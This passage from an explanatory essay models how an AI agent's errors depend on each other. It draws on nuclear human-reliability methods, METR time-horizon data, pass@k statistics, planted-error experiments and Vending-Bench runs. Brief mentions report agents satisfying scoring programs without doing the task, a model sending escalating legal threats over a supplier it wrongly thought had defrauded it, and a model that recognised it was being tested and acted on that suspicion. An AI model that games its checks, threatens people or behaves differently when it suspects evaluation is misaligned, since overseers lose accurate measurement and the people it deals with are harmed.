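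He also points out that analysts now commonly apply THERP's equations between whole human failure events, such as failing to operate a particular system. Its designers intended them for use between small tasks within a single event. Boring doesn't call this wrong, but it is another reason to be careful with the five values.

### Finding a reason for the dependence

Progress since THERP has been slow, according to Hamza, in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*. Later methods mostly either keep a scale of levels or connect events in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of conditional probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer approach is to ask how the first failure changes the situation for the second. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, tell the analyst to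 look for five links between two failures:

- the same function or system
- closeness in time
- the same people
- the same location
- the same procedure

If two failures have no link, they count as independent. The second failure is certain if both tasks use the same faulty procedure, the fault is likely to cause the first failure, and nobody has a chance to recover from it between the tasks.

Most pairs fall between these extremes, and the analyst then considers how the two tasks could be linked. The first failure might use up time, hide a warning, or leave the crew with a wrong idea of what is happening. The two tasks might also compete for the same staff or equipment. Kichline and colleagues cite the accident at Three Mile Island as an example of a wrong idea that persists, since the operators didn't add water because they didn't think they needed it.

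Each effect that applies has a value, d. It is 0.002 if the outcome of the first failure merely distracts people, and 0.35 if the failure leaves them with the wrong idea of the situation while they follow the same procedure. If P₂ is the second task's ordinary error probability, its probability after the first failure is

1 − (1 − P₂)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

Suppose P₂ is 0.001, and the first failure adds a 0.05 chance of failure by biasing the crew's view of the problem and a 0.1 chance by leaving them less than twice the time they need. The second task then fails with probability 1 − 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 15%, which is close to THERP's result for moderate dependence.

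With only one effect, this formula is the same as Yang and Park's, with a equal to d. The advantage of the newer method is that the analyst has to justify each part of a, which helps identify remedies. In this example, giving the crew more than four times the time they need would lower the probability to about 5%.

Kichline and colleagues also say that a success between two failures breaks the dependence, provided the success is relevant. Restoring power out in the plant may not correct a mistaken belief in the control room. Similarly, an agent that has misread a request can successfully list a folder without correcting its misreading.

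### A minimum for joint probabilities

Multiplying small probabilities soon gives implausibly small results. Four independent failures, each with a probability of one in a thousand, would occur together once in a trillion times. The usual remedy is to set a minimum joint probability, which Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, trace to the US regulator's guide to good practice. The guide suggested that the joint probability of all the human failures in an accident sequence shouldn't normally be lower than about one in 100,000, because events such as a heart attack are hard to rule out. Later documents sometimes lowered the minimum to one in a million. Presley and colleagues say that neither number has a particular technical basis.

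A floor does protect against some real mistakes. Analysts' software discards very improbable sequences, so if an analyst wrongly assumes that errors are independent, the software may drop a dangerous sequence from the analysis. The models also leave out illness, poor safety culture and other influences that can affect a whole series of actions.

But a floor gives the same probability to a sequence with two chances of recovery and one with five, which can distort decisions about training. It can also lead analysts to count one cause several times. Suppose a heart attack with a probability of 0.00001 is the reason for the floor in two sequences. Adding their probabilities gives 0.00002, although it is the same heart attack in both. Presley and colleagues recommend calculating without a floor and then adding one to see whether it would change the decision. If it would, the analyst should examine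 the sequences responsible.

Kichline and colleagues leave open how to apply a minimum. The latest proposal comes from EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes its final version. Analysts group actions that could fail for a common reason and estimate the probability of that common failure. They then add one separate event, for dependencies that nobody has analysed, next to almost every action operators take after an accident begins. Since it is the same event everywhere, the software should count it only once, which would answer the objection about double counting. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaw but wanted better documentation of the technical basis for identifying the groups.

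The same problem arises when a developer puts several checks on an agent. Three checks that each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in a million if they were independent. But if all three miss one error in ten thousand because the request was ambiguous, the combined miss rate is at least one in ten thousand. A fourth check that relies on the same request will hardly change it.

### Why dependence helps a chain and hurts a check

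THERP's failure equations apply after an error, but the chance of finishing a long run without one depends on the error rate after a success. The two rates have to be consistent. Herberger and Boring (2016) show in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that THERP's equations can break the laws of probability when two events have different overall rates. If one event happens 70% of the time and another 4%, the second can happen in at most 5.7% of the cases in which the first does, but THERP's equation for complete dependence would put this figure at 100%. The conflict disappears when the two rates are equal, as they are for a chain of steps with the same average error rate. Herberger and Boring also note that THERP ignores negative dependence, as when an operator who has failed to start one pump takes more care with the next.

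Suppose an agent makes errors at 1% of its steps on average, and dependence between neighbouring steps is high, so the step after an error goes wrong with probability 0.505. The error rate after a correct step must then be 0.5% to keep the average at 1%. The chance of 100 steps without an error is 0.99 × 0.995⁹⁹, or about 60%, compared with 37% for independent errors.

Suppose the agent makes errors at 1% of steps and a checker inspects every step. If the checker's failures were independent of the agent's, it would miss 10% of the errors, leaving errors in 0.1% of steps. With high dependence, it would miss 55%, leaving errors in 0.55% of steps.

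| Dependence | 100 steps without an error, no checker | Steps with an uncaught error, with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 37% | 0.1% |
| Low | 38% | 0.15% |
| Moderate | 42% | 0.23% |
| High | 60% | 0.55% |
| Complete | 99% | 1% |

At given error rates, a chain succeeds more often when its errors fall in the same runs, because one failed step is enough to fail a run. A check catches fewer errors when the agent and the checker tend to fail together, because an error gets through only when both fail.

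Dependence between errors raises the chance of a clean run only if the average error rate stays fixed. If errors made further errors more likely but the error rate after a correct step stayed at 1%, the chance of a clean run would still be 37%, and the average error rate would rise to about 2%.

In a chain with a steady average error rate, a is the error rate after an error minus the rate after a success. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, those rates were 40.4% and 3.0%, so a is about 37%. This is between THERP's moderate and high levels, though part of it may be indirect dependence.

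To measure how much a checker's errors depend on the agent's, the developer can compare how often it misses randomly planted errors with how often it misses the agent's own. The first rate shows roughly how well the checker works when its failures are unrelated to the agent's. The second also reflects errors that the checker is likely to miss for the same reason the agent made them. If a checker misses 10% of the planted errors and 55% of the agent's own, as in the example, a is 50%. Improving this checker until it caught every planted error would only reduce uncaught errors from 0.55% to 0.5% of steps. A different checker that still missed 10% of planted errors, but whose errors depended little on the agent's, would reduce them to about 0.15%.

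## METR's task suite and the shape of failure over task length

The rule pⁿ predicts how quickly an agent's success rate falls as its tasks get longer. The best-known data for testing that prediction come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

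### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's original suite grew to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times a task by paying professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to complete it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. When a task has no usable human times, METR relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

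An agent then attempts each task from a fresh start, usually six or eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results of each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which (t/h)^β equals 1/4, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

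A horizon measures a task's difficulty by how many hours it takes a person, so it doesn't give the number of steps n. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. The people METR times are also new to the code they work on, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire.

In 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The earlier model o3 had reached 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). GPT-5 therefore extended the 50% horizon by about half, but the 80% horizon by only a quarter.

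### The update of November 2026

In May 2026 METR warned that its suite could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks, and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

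Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models were clearly below it a year ago.

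METR also used fewer tasks to assess the newest models. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, one of which involved rating conceptual arguments. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one machine-learning task and information from Anthropic, the developer.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would lengthen the horizons by 28–47%.

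Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than a benchmark, but its size depends heavily on how many of the companies' tasks were impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any length.

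### The half-life model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate, measured per unit of task length, is constant. This is the rule pⁿ with task length in place of steps. The agent then has a half-life T, equal to its 50% horizon, and

P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

Each additional half-life T halves the success rate, to 25% for a task of length 2T and 12.5% for one of length 3T. The agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length T × log₂(1/p), so its 80% horizon is 0.32 of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete 80% of 13-hour tasks and 99% of 35-minute tasks.

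The model needs only one number per agent, but it overestimates success on short tasks. For GPT-5, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while METR measured 25 minutes.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has since changed his mind. His reason was an analysis of METR's data from January 2026, in which Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve. Survival analysts use this curve when the hazard may change:

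P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's original one. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with task length, as it does for parts that wear out. If k is below 1, it falls.

Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord says they cluster around 0.6, which means doubling a task's length lowers the hazard by 24%. For METR's human testers, k was about 0.37, so doubling the length lowers it by 35%. Newer models have longer horizons but about the same k, so the curve has stretched over the years but kept its shape.

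Ord now concludes that agents do better than his first model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. At k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon. If all horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take about three years to reach the current 50% horizon, compared with less than two years under a constant hazard.

### Three curves for one model

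Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how much the choice of curve matters. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was a little over an hour, which the table enters as 70 minutes. The exponential curve has only one parameter, so it matches only the 50% horizon, while the other two curves match both.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 90% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
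|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 minutes | 1 h 49 min | 3 h 52 min | 12 h | 10% |
| Weibull, k = 0.49 | 7 seconds | 15 minutes | 70 minutes | 12 h | 29% |
| Logistic, β = 0.59 | 19 seconds | 18 minutes | 70 minutes | 12 h | 33% |

The exponential curve is clearly wrong here, since it puts the 80% horizon more than three times too high. The Weibull and logistic curves both imply a falling hazard and are hard to tell apart over most of the range, but they differ on very short tasks. For one-minute tasks, the Weibull gives a 2.8% failure rate and the logistic gives 2.0%. Even if METR knew both horizons exactly, it would need about 2,400 different one-minute tasks for a good chance of telling these rates apart. Ord reports that in Hamilton's analysis, where the curves need not pass through the same two points, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord slightly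 prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, and he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. The figures of 7 and 19 seconds are therefore best treated as a reason not to extend either curve that far.

A test in METR's note shows that even the 50% horizon depends on the shortest tasks. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. A logistic curve allows for very little failure on easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks.

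One of METR's alternative curves caps the success rate at 99.5% for tasks of any length. The cap comes from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. Under this cap, an agent has no 99.9% horizon. For recent models, METR's reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Task selection adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. Excluding the publicly available tasks reduces Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's horizon.

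### Different tasks, not different moments

A falling hazard may not describe how risk changes within a single run. If it does, an agent is most likely to go wrong early, while it is working out what to do, and becomes safer once it has done so. A developer would then have reason to concentrate checks at the start.

The curve can't support that conclusion, because METR records only whether a run succeeded. The points at one hour and ten hours come from different tasks of those lengths, so the curve doesn't track any single run from its first hour to its tenth.

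Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy. For each hour of task length, the agent has a constant 40% chance of failing on a hard task and a constant 2% chance on an easy one.

| Task length | Hard tasks solved | Easy tasks solved | All tasks solved | Apparent chance of failing in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 98% | 79% | 16% |
| 5 hours | 8% | 90% | 49% | 5% |
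| 10 hours | 0.6% | 82% | 41% | 2% |

The apparent hazard falls by a factor of seven between one hour and ten. By ten hours, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so its remaining successes are almost all on easy tasks, which decline slowly. Someone who used the last column to place checks would skip the tenth hour of a hard task, even though the agent is as likely to fail then as in the first hour.

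A mixture of tasks can even hide a hazard that rises within each run, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. So k below 1 is compatible with agents whose error rates fall, stay constant, or rise during a run. Only data from inside runs can distinguish these possibilities.

In an October 2026 re-analysis of all 228 tasks and 26 models, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found direct evidence that the time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than their baseline did on every measure they reported, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

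The new curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly more difficult for a model, so progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one required much less improvement than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The apparent hazard there is close to zero, but agents do not stop making mistakes between minutes 2 and 30 of a task. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may bring further flat or steep stretches, which matters because METR's suite has just added longer tasks. For the strongest models in their data, though, the choice of curve made little difference.

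Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. If some tasks labelled as ten hours really take three, the measured success rate at ten hours will be too high. Such errors lower k even when the true hazard is constant, though probably only slightly, because task lengths in the suite range from one second to 30 hours.

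Ord sees an important gap between how people's and models' success rates fall with task length, which could have a similar explanation. The human curve pools many people with different skills, while each model's curve describes one model, and mixing strong and weak testers lowers k just as mixing easy and hard tasks does. The lower k for people might instead mean that they are better at correcting their own mistakes. To tell which explanation is right, METR would need enough attempts by the same person to fit a curve for that person alone.

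### Splitting a task among fresh agents

A falling hazard also seems to be a reason not to divide a long task among several agents, because each new agent would start again in the early phase, when failure is most likely. In the table, an agent solves 79% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. Eight one-hour tasks in a row would all succeed only 0.79⁸ = 15% of the time, so splitting the work appears to cut the success rate by almost two thirds.

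Splitting doesn't change the average success rate in this example. A task's eight pieces are either all hard or all easy, so eight fresh agents succeed on 0.6⁸ = 2% of the hard tasks and 0.98⁸ = 85% of the easy ones. The average is 43%, the same as for one agent. The 15% figure is wrong because it comes from treating the pieces of one task as eight unrelated tasks from the whole suite.

Whether to split the work should depend on other considerations. A fresh agent doesn't inherit its predecessor's mistaken assumptions unless they are in the files or the handover note, but it also doesn't know what its predecessor tried. That gap is a serious problem for tasks METR counts as long. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that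 makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A developer can measure the net effect of splitting, which the curve over task lengths doesn't show, by giving the same long tasks to a single agent and to a chain of fresh ones.

### Separating difficulty from luck

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent has an even chance at each task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the other half. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated attempts at each task.

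Two measures make the difference visible. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent solves a given task with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Both have to be calculated for each task and then averaged, because calculating them from the average success rate would treat every task as equally difficult.

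If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. The unbiased estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Three successes in six attempts give a pass^2 of 3/15, or 20%. Squaring the 50% success rate would give 25%, and on average this shortcut overstates an agent's consistency.

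METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the middle row of the table, GPT-5 has an even chance of success on each task with mixed results.

| What the 50% success rate consists of | pass^6 | pass^2 | pass@2 | pass@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
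| An even chance on every task | 2% | 25% | 75% | 98% |
| One third always, one third never, one third by chance | 34% | 42% | 58% | 66% |
| Half always, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-5's pattern of failures is roughly midway between what luck alone and task difficulty alone would produce. Its failures are more predictable than you would expect from its success rate alone, which helps anyone who can find out in advance which tasks it fails.

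Other models show this pattern too. Nguyen and Fithian looked at every set of attempts by one model at one task. If attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on human time, as in their baseline curve, about 60% of the sets would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Two tasks of equal length can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a given model, and this kind of variation produces a falling hazard.

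### When a retry works as recovery

Starting again from scratch is the simplest recovery step, but how often it works depends on what caused the failure. With GPT-5's pattern, two thirds of failed first attempts come from tasks that it never solves, and a second attempt succeeds after only one failure in six, compared with half if every attempt at every task had a 50% chance of success. A third attempt, after two failures, succeeds 10% of the time, and a fourth 6%, because each failure makes it more likely that the task is one the agent can't do.

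An attempt at one of these tasks fails half the time overall, but five times in six after an earlier failure on the same task. In the terms used for the reactor simulator, this is a 67% degree of dependence, which is above THERP's high level. The dependence is indirect, since the second agent has no information about the first attempt and the two share only the task, the model and the harness. Changing one of those is more promising than making a fifth identical attempt. The developer could clarify the request, supply a missing tool or switch to a model with different weaknesses.

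A retry also needs something that recognises failure. pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, but a user with six different answers still has to find the right one. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result and wrongly accepts one incorrect result in ten, and the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something or the attempts run out. For tasks with GPT-5's pattern, the outcomes would be:

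| Attempts allowed | Correct result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 2 | 58% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 | 63% | 19% | 18% |

Going from one attempt to six adds 13 percentage points of correct results and 14 of wrong ones that the checker accepts. The wrong ones come mainly from tasks the agent can't do, where every further attempt is another chance to get past the checker. A second attempt is fairly worthwhile here, but a sixth isn't unless the checker is much better or a wrong answer does little harm. METR also faces imperfect checking, because agents sometimes satisfy a scoring program without doing the task. It searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual inspection, and several people review the flagged runs.

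Finally, each new attempt has to start from the original state. METR can arrange this because its tasks are self-contained, and a developer can do the same for an agent that edits a copy of some code. But once an agent has emailed half the customers, the original state can't be restored, and the agent making the next attempt has to work out which customers have already been emailed.

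## A running-sum test: do earlier errors cause later ones?

METR's data can't show whether an agent's error rate rises during a run. To find out, researchers need a task in which a program can score every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses such a task, built from simple addition.

### A task with no planning in it

The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it receives one word, adds that word's number to a running total, and writes down the new total without showing any working. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57. The prompt supplies the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to carry out the instructions.

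Sinha and colleagues score the answers in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is right, even if it started from a wrong total. For example, a model that wrongly writes 90 for "alarm" and then answers 59 for "coach" has made a correct update. A single mistake lowers turn accuracy only for the turn in which it happens, although every later total is also wrong.

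Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each ran 100 sequences. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, and larger models lasted for more turns. But even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, which implies an average error rate of about 4.5% per turn. At a constant error rate of 1%, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, so the error rate wasn't constant.

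The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so the arithmetic itself is not the problem. When they received the numbers directly but had to keep a running total, their accuracy fell slowly. The full task, which combines the lookup with the running total, was clearly harder.

### Planting errors in the history

Turn accuracy might fall because the input gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If only length mattered, the share of wrong answers would not affect accuracy.

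Length and earlier errors both lowered accuracy. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when it sees its own errors in its input. Their explanation is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a wrong sum is a likely continuation of a history full of wrong sums.

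Larger models lose much less accuracy as tasks get longer. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors in that history grew.

Reasoning before answering did solve the problem, at least for the Qwen3 models. In thinking mode, which developers train with reinforcement learning, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards right answers instead of likely ones. Another is that the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. Simpler measures did less:

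- Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps, without this kind of training, still self-conditioned.
- When the prompt told models to recheck the previous total at every turn, Gemma3 improved at first, but the extra text soon filled its context window. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, because they often made mistakes while checking.

Reasoning also increases how much a model can do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent and none was corrected, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 9,750 additions. These models are from 2025, so current ones can probably handle more words.

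It is harder to say how common self-conditioning is in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). This is much weaker evidence than the planted errors, since an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may be copying itself or may have misunderstood the task from the start.

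### Drift in imitation learning

Researchers who train machines to imitate experts met a related problem long before language models. A program that learns to steer by copying a human driver learns mostly from examples in the middle of the road. If it drifts towards the edge, its training hardly covers the situation, so it is more likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting bound on errors grows with the square of the task's length.

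The reasoning is short. Suppose the learner goes wrong with probability ε in situations that the expert would reach, and in the worst case makes a mistake at every step after its first one. In a run of T steps, a first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in total. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could happen, the expected number is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

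If ε is 0.1%, a run of 100 steps could contain up to about 5 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if the learner always stayed on familiar ground. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the limit to about 20. For a given length, the chance of a run without mistakes is the same whether or not mistakes lead the learner off familiar ground, because a learner that has made no mistakes is still on it.

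Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to train the learner over several rounds of interaction, so that it also practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to. This can bring the growth back to roughly linear. Reinforcement learning gives language models similar practice, which fits the result for Qwen3's thinking mode.

The running-sum test doesn't really measure this kind of drift, though, because a wrong total doesn't put the model in an unfamiliar situation. Adding −31 to 90 is as easy as adding it to 88. Drift is more likely in a coding task, where a bad edit can break a project in a way the model has rarely seen.

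### Estimating dependence from planted errors

In an experiment with planted errors, k is simply the error rate with a clean history.

Suppose a developer replays one step of an agent's task 1,000 times with a clean history and finds 20 errors, so k is 2%. The developer then replays it 50 times with an error planted in the step before, and the agent goes wrong 12 times, or 24%. The estimator from the reactor study gives

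a = (0.24 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 22%

With 50 replays, the 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about 11% to 37%, which rules out both THERP's low level (5%) and its high level (50%). The uncertainty in *k* changes the estimate by only about one percentage point. The clean history has to be as long as the one with the error, or the estimate will include the effect of length.

The answer also depends on what counts as an error. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of records to process one at a time. Each answer began with the number of records so far, which the model had to work out by adding one to its previous count. In each of 20 runs, Serval raised the count in one answer by 10. The count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later in every run.

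Those later answers contain no errors if we score them like turn accuracy, because the model kept adding one correctly. But they are all wrong when compared with the true count, and the degree of dependence is 100%. Someone who uses the ledger cares about the true count, but a developer who wants to fix the agent needs both scores. If only the score against the true count is bad, the agent is working correctly from a wrong number.

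An estimate from neighbouring steps can also miss a slow build-up of errors. If only the previous step mattered, the rates in the example (2% after a correct step and 24% after a wrong one) would produce an average error rate of 2.6%. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the share of errors in the whole history. Suppose the error rate at each step is 2% plus b times the share of earlier steps that went wrong. The rate settles near 4% if b is 0.5, but if b is 0.9 it reaches about 9% by step 100 and keeps rising slowly towards 20%. A developer could estimate b by planting errors in, for example, 0%, 25% and 50% of the history and measuring how steeply the error rate rises.

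### Long runs in richer settings

In the original Vending-Bench, derailed runs typically began with a small misunderstanding. The benchmark's developers, quoted in the technology news site The Decoder, mention misread delivery schedules and forgotten orders. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had defrauded it and sent increasingly extreme legal threats. This looks mostly like wrong state carried forward, since all the threats followed from one false belief.

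In the current version, a model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. This version adds more realistic problems, such as adversarial suppliers (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), a co-founder of the company behind the test, says a run lasts 2,000 turns and shows a slide on which the other benchmarks have 175 or fewer.

The best models no longer seem to collapse completely. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page with an average of $15,515, plus or minus $1,074, over five runs. If one run had ended with nothing and the other four had earned equal amounts, the standard error would be 25% of the average, and the standard deviation more than twice that. Astra's margin is 7% of its average, so none of its runs can have ended near zero. A run could still have derailed late, after earning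 most of its money.

A poor result can also occur without a derailment. 新智元 (2026), in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a vending-machine test. The model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, and it placed only orders too small for wholesale prices. If suspicion caused the small orders, one belief worsened a year of decisions without any order causing the next. That would be indirect dependence, in the sense used for the reactor operators.

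In *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2027, posted September 2026) look more directly at errors within runs. At each step, they compare the task state implied by an agent's actions and messages with the true state. They define an error cascade as an unbroken series of steps with a large mismatch. In simulated customer-service jobs for a shop, a model that assumed independent errors at the same average rate produced less clustering and fewer long cascades than the actual runs. A two-state model, in which the chance of an error depends on whether the previous step was wrong, matched the runs more closely.

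Song and Cai describe these cascades using terms from physics, such as avalanches and critical states, but they concede that simple persistence explains part of the pattern. Hard tasks may also explain some of the pattern. Early signs of trouble in a run predicted later failure only modestly, and task difficulty predicted it about as well.

Not all agents get stuck. In ALFWorld, agents dropped wrong beliefs quickly but often dropped correct ones too. This is nearly the opposite of a meltdown, and a check that makes such an agent reconsider may do as much harm as good.

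Song and Cai also take the share of an agent's actions that are valid and subtract a score, from 0 to 1, for how well its picture of the task matches the truth. When agents on GAIA drew intermediate conclusions, the difference was 0.857, so at least 85.7% of the actions were valid while the score was at most 0.143. A checker that only tests whether each action is valid would have caught very little.

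Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code that simulates chains of physical events in three dimensions. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short chains, although its score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. We can't tell from these results why the scores fell, since a longer chain may also be harder to simulate.

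The same difficulty affects *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), which tested 18 models on questions about videos, with clues arriving over several turns. Models abandoned a wrong answer on the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after giving it for four or more turns in a row. Repeating a wrong answer may make a model less likely to abandon it, but long streaks also come disproportionately from hard questions, just as repeated failures in METR's data come from tasks that the agent can't do.

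### Three causes and their remedies

An earlier error can lead to later ones because the agent keeps building on a wrong result, or because the model imitates its past mistakes. Length can also reduce accuracy without any earlier error. These three causes have different tests and remedies.

| Cause | Sign in a replay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
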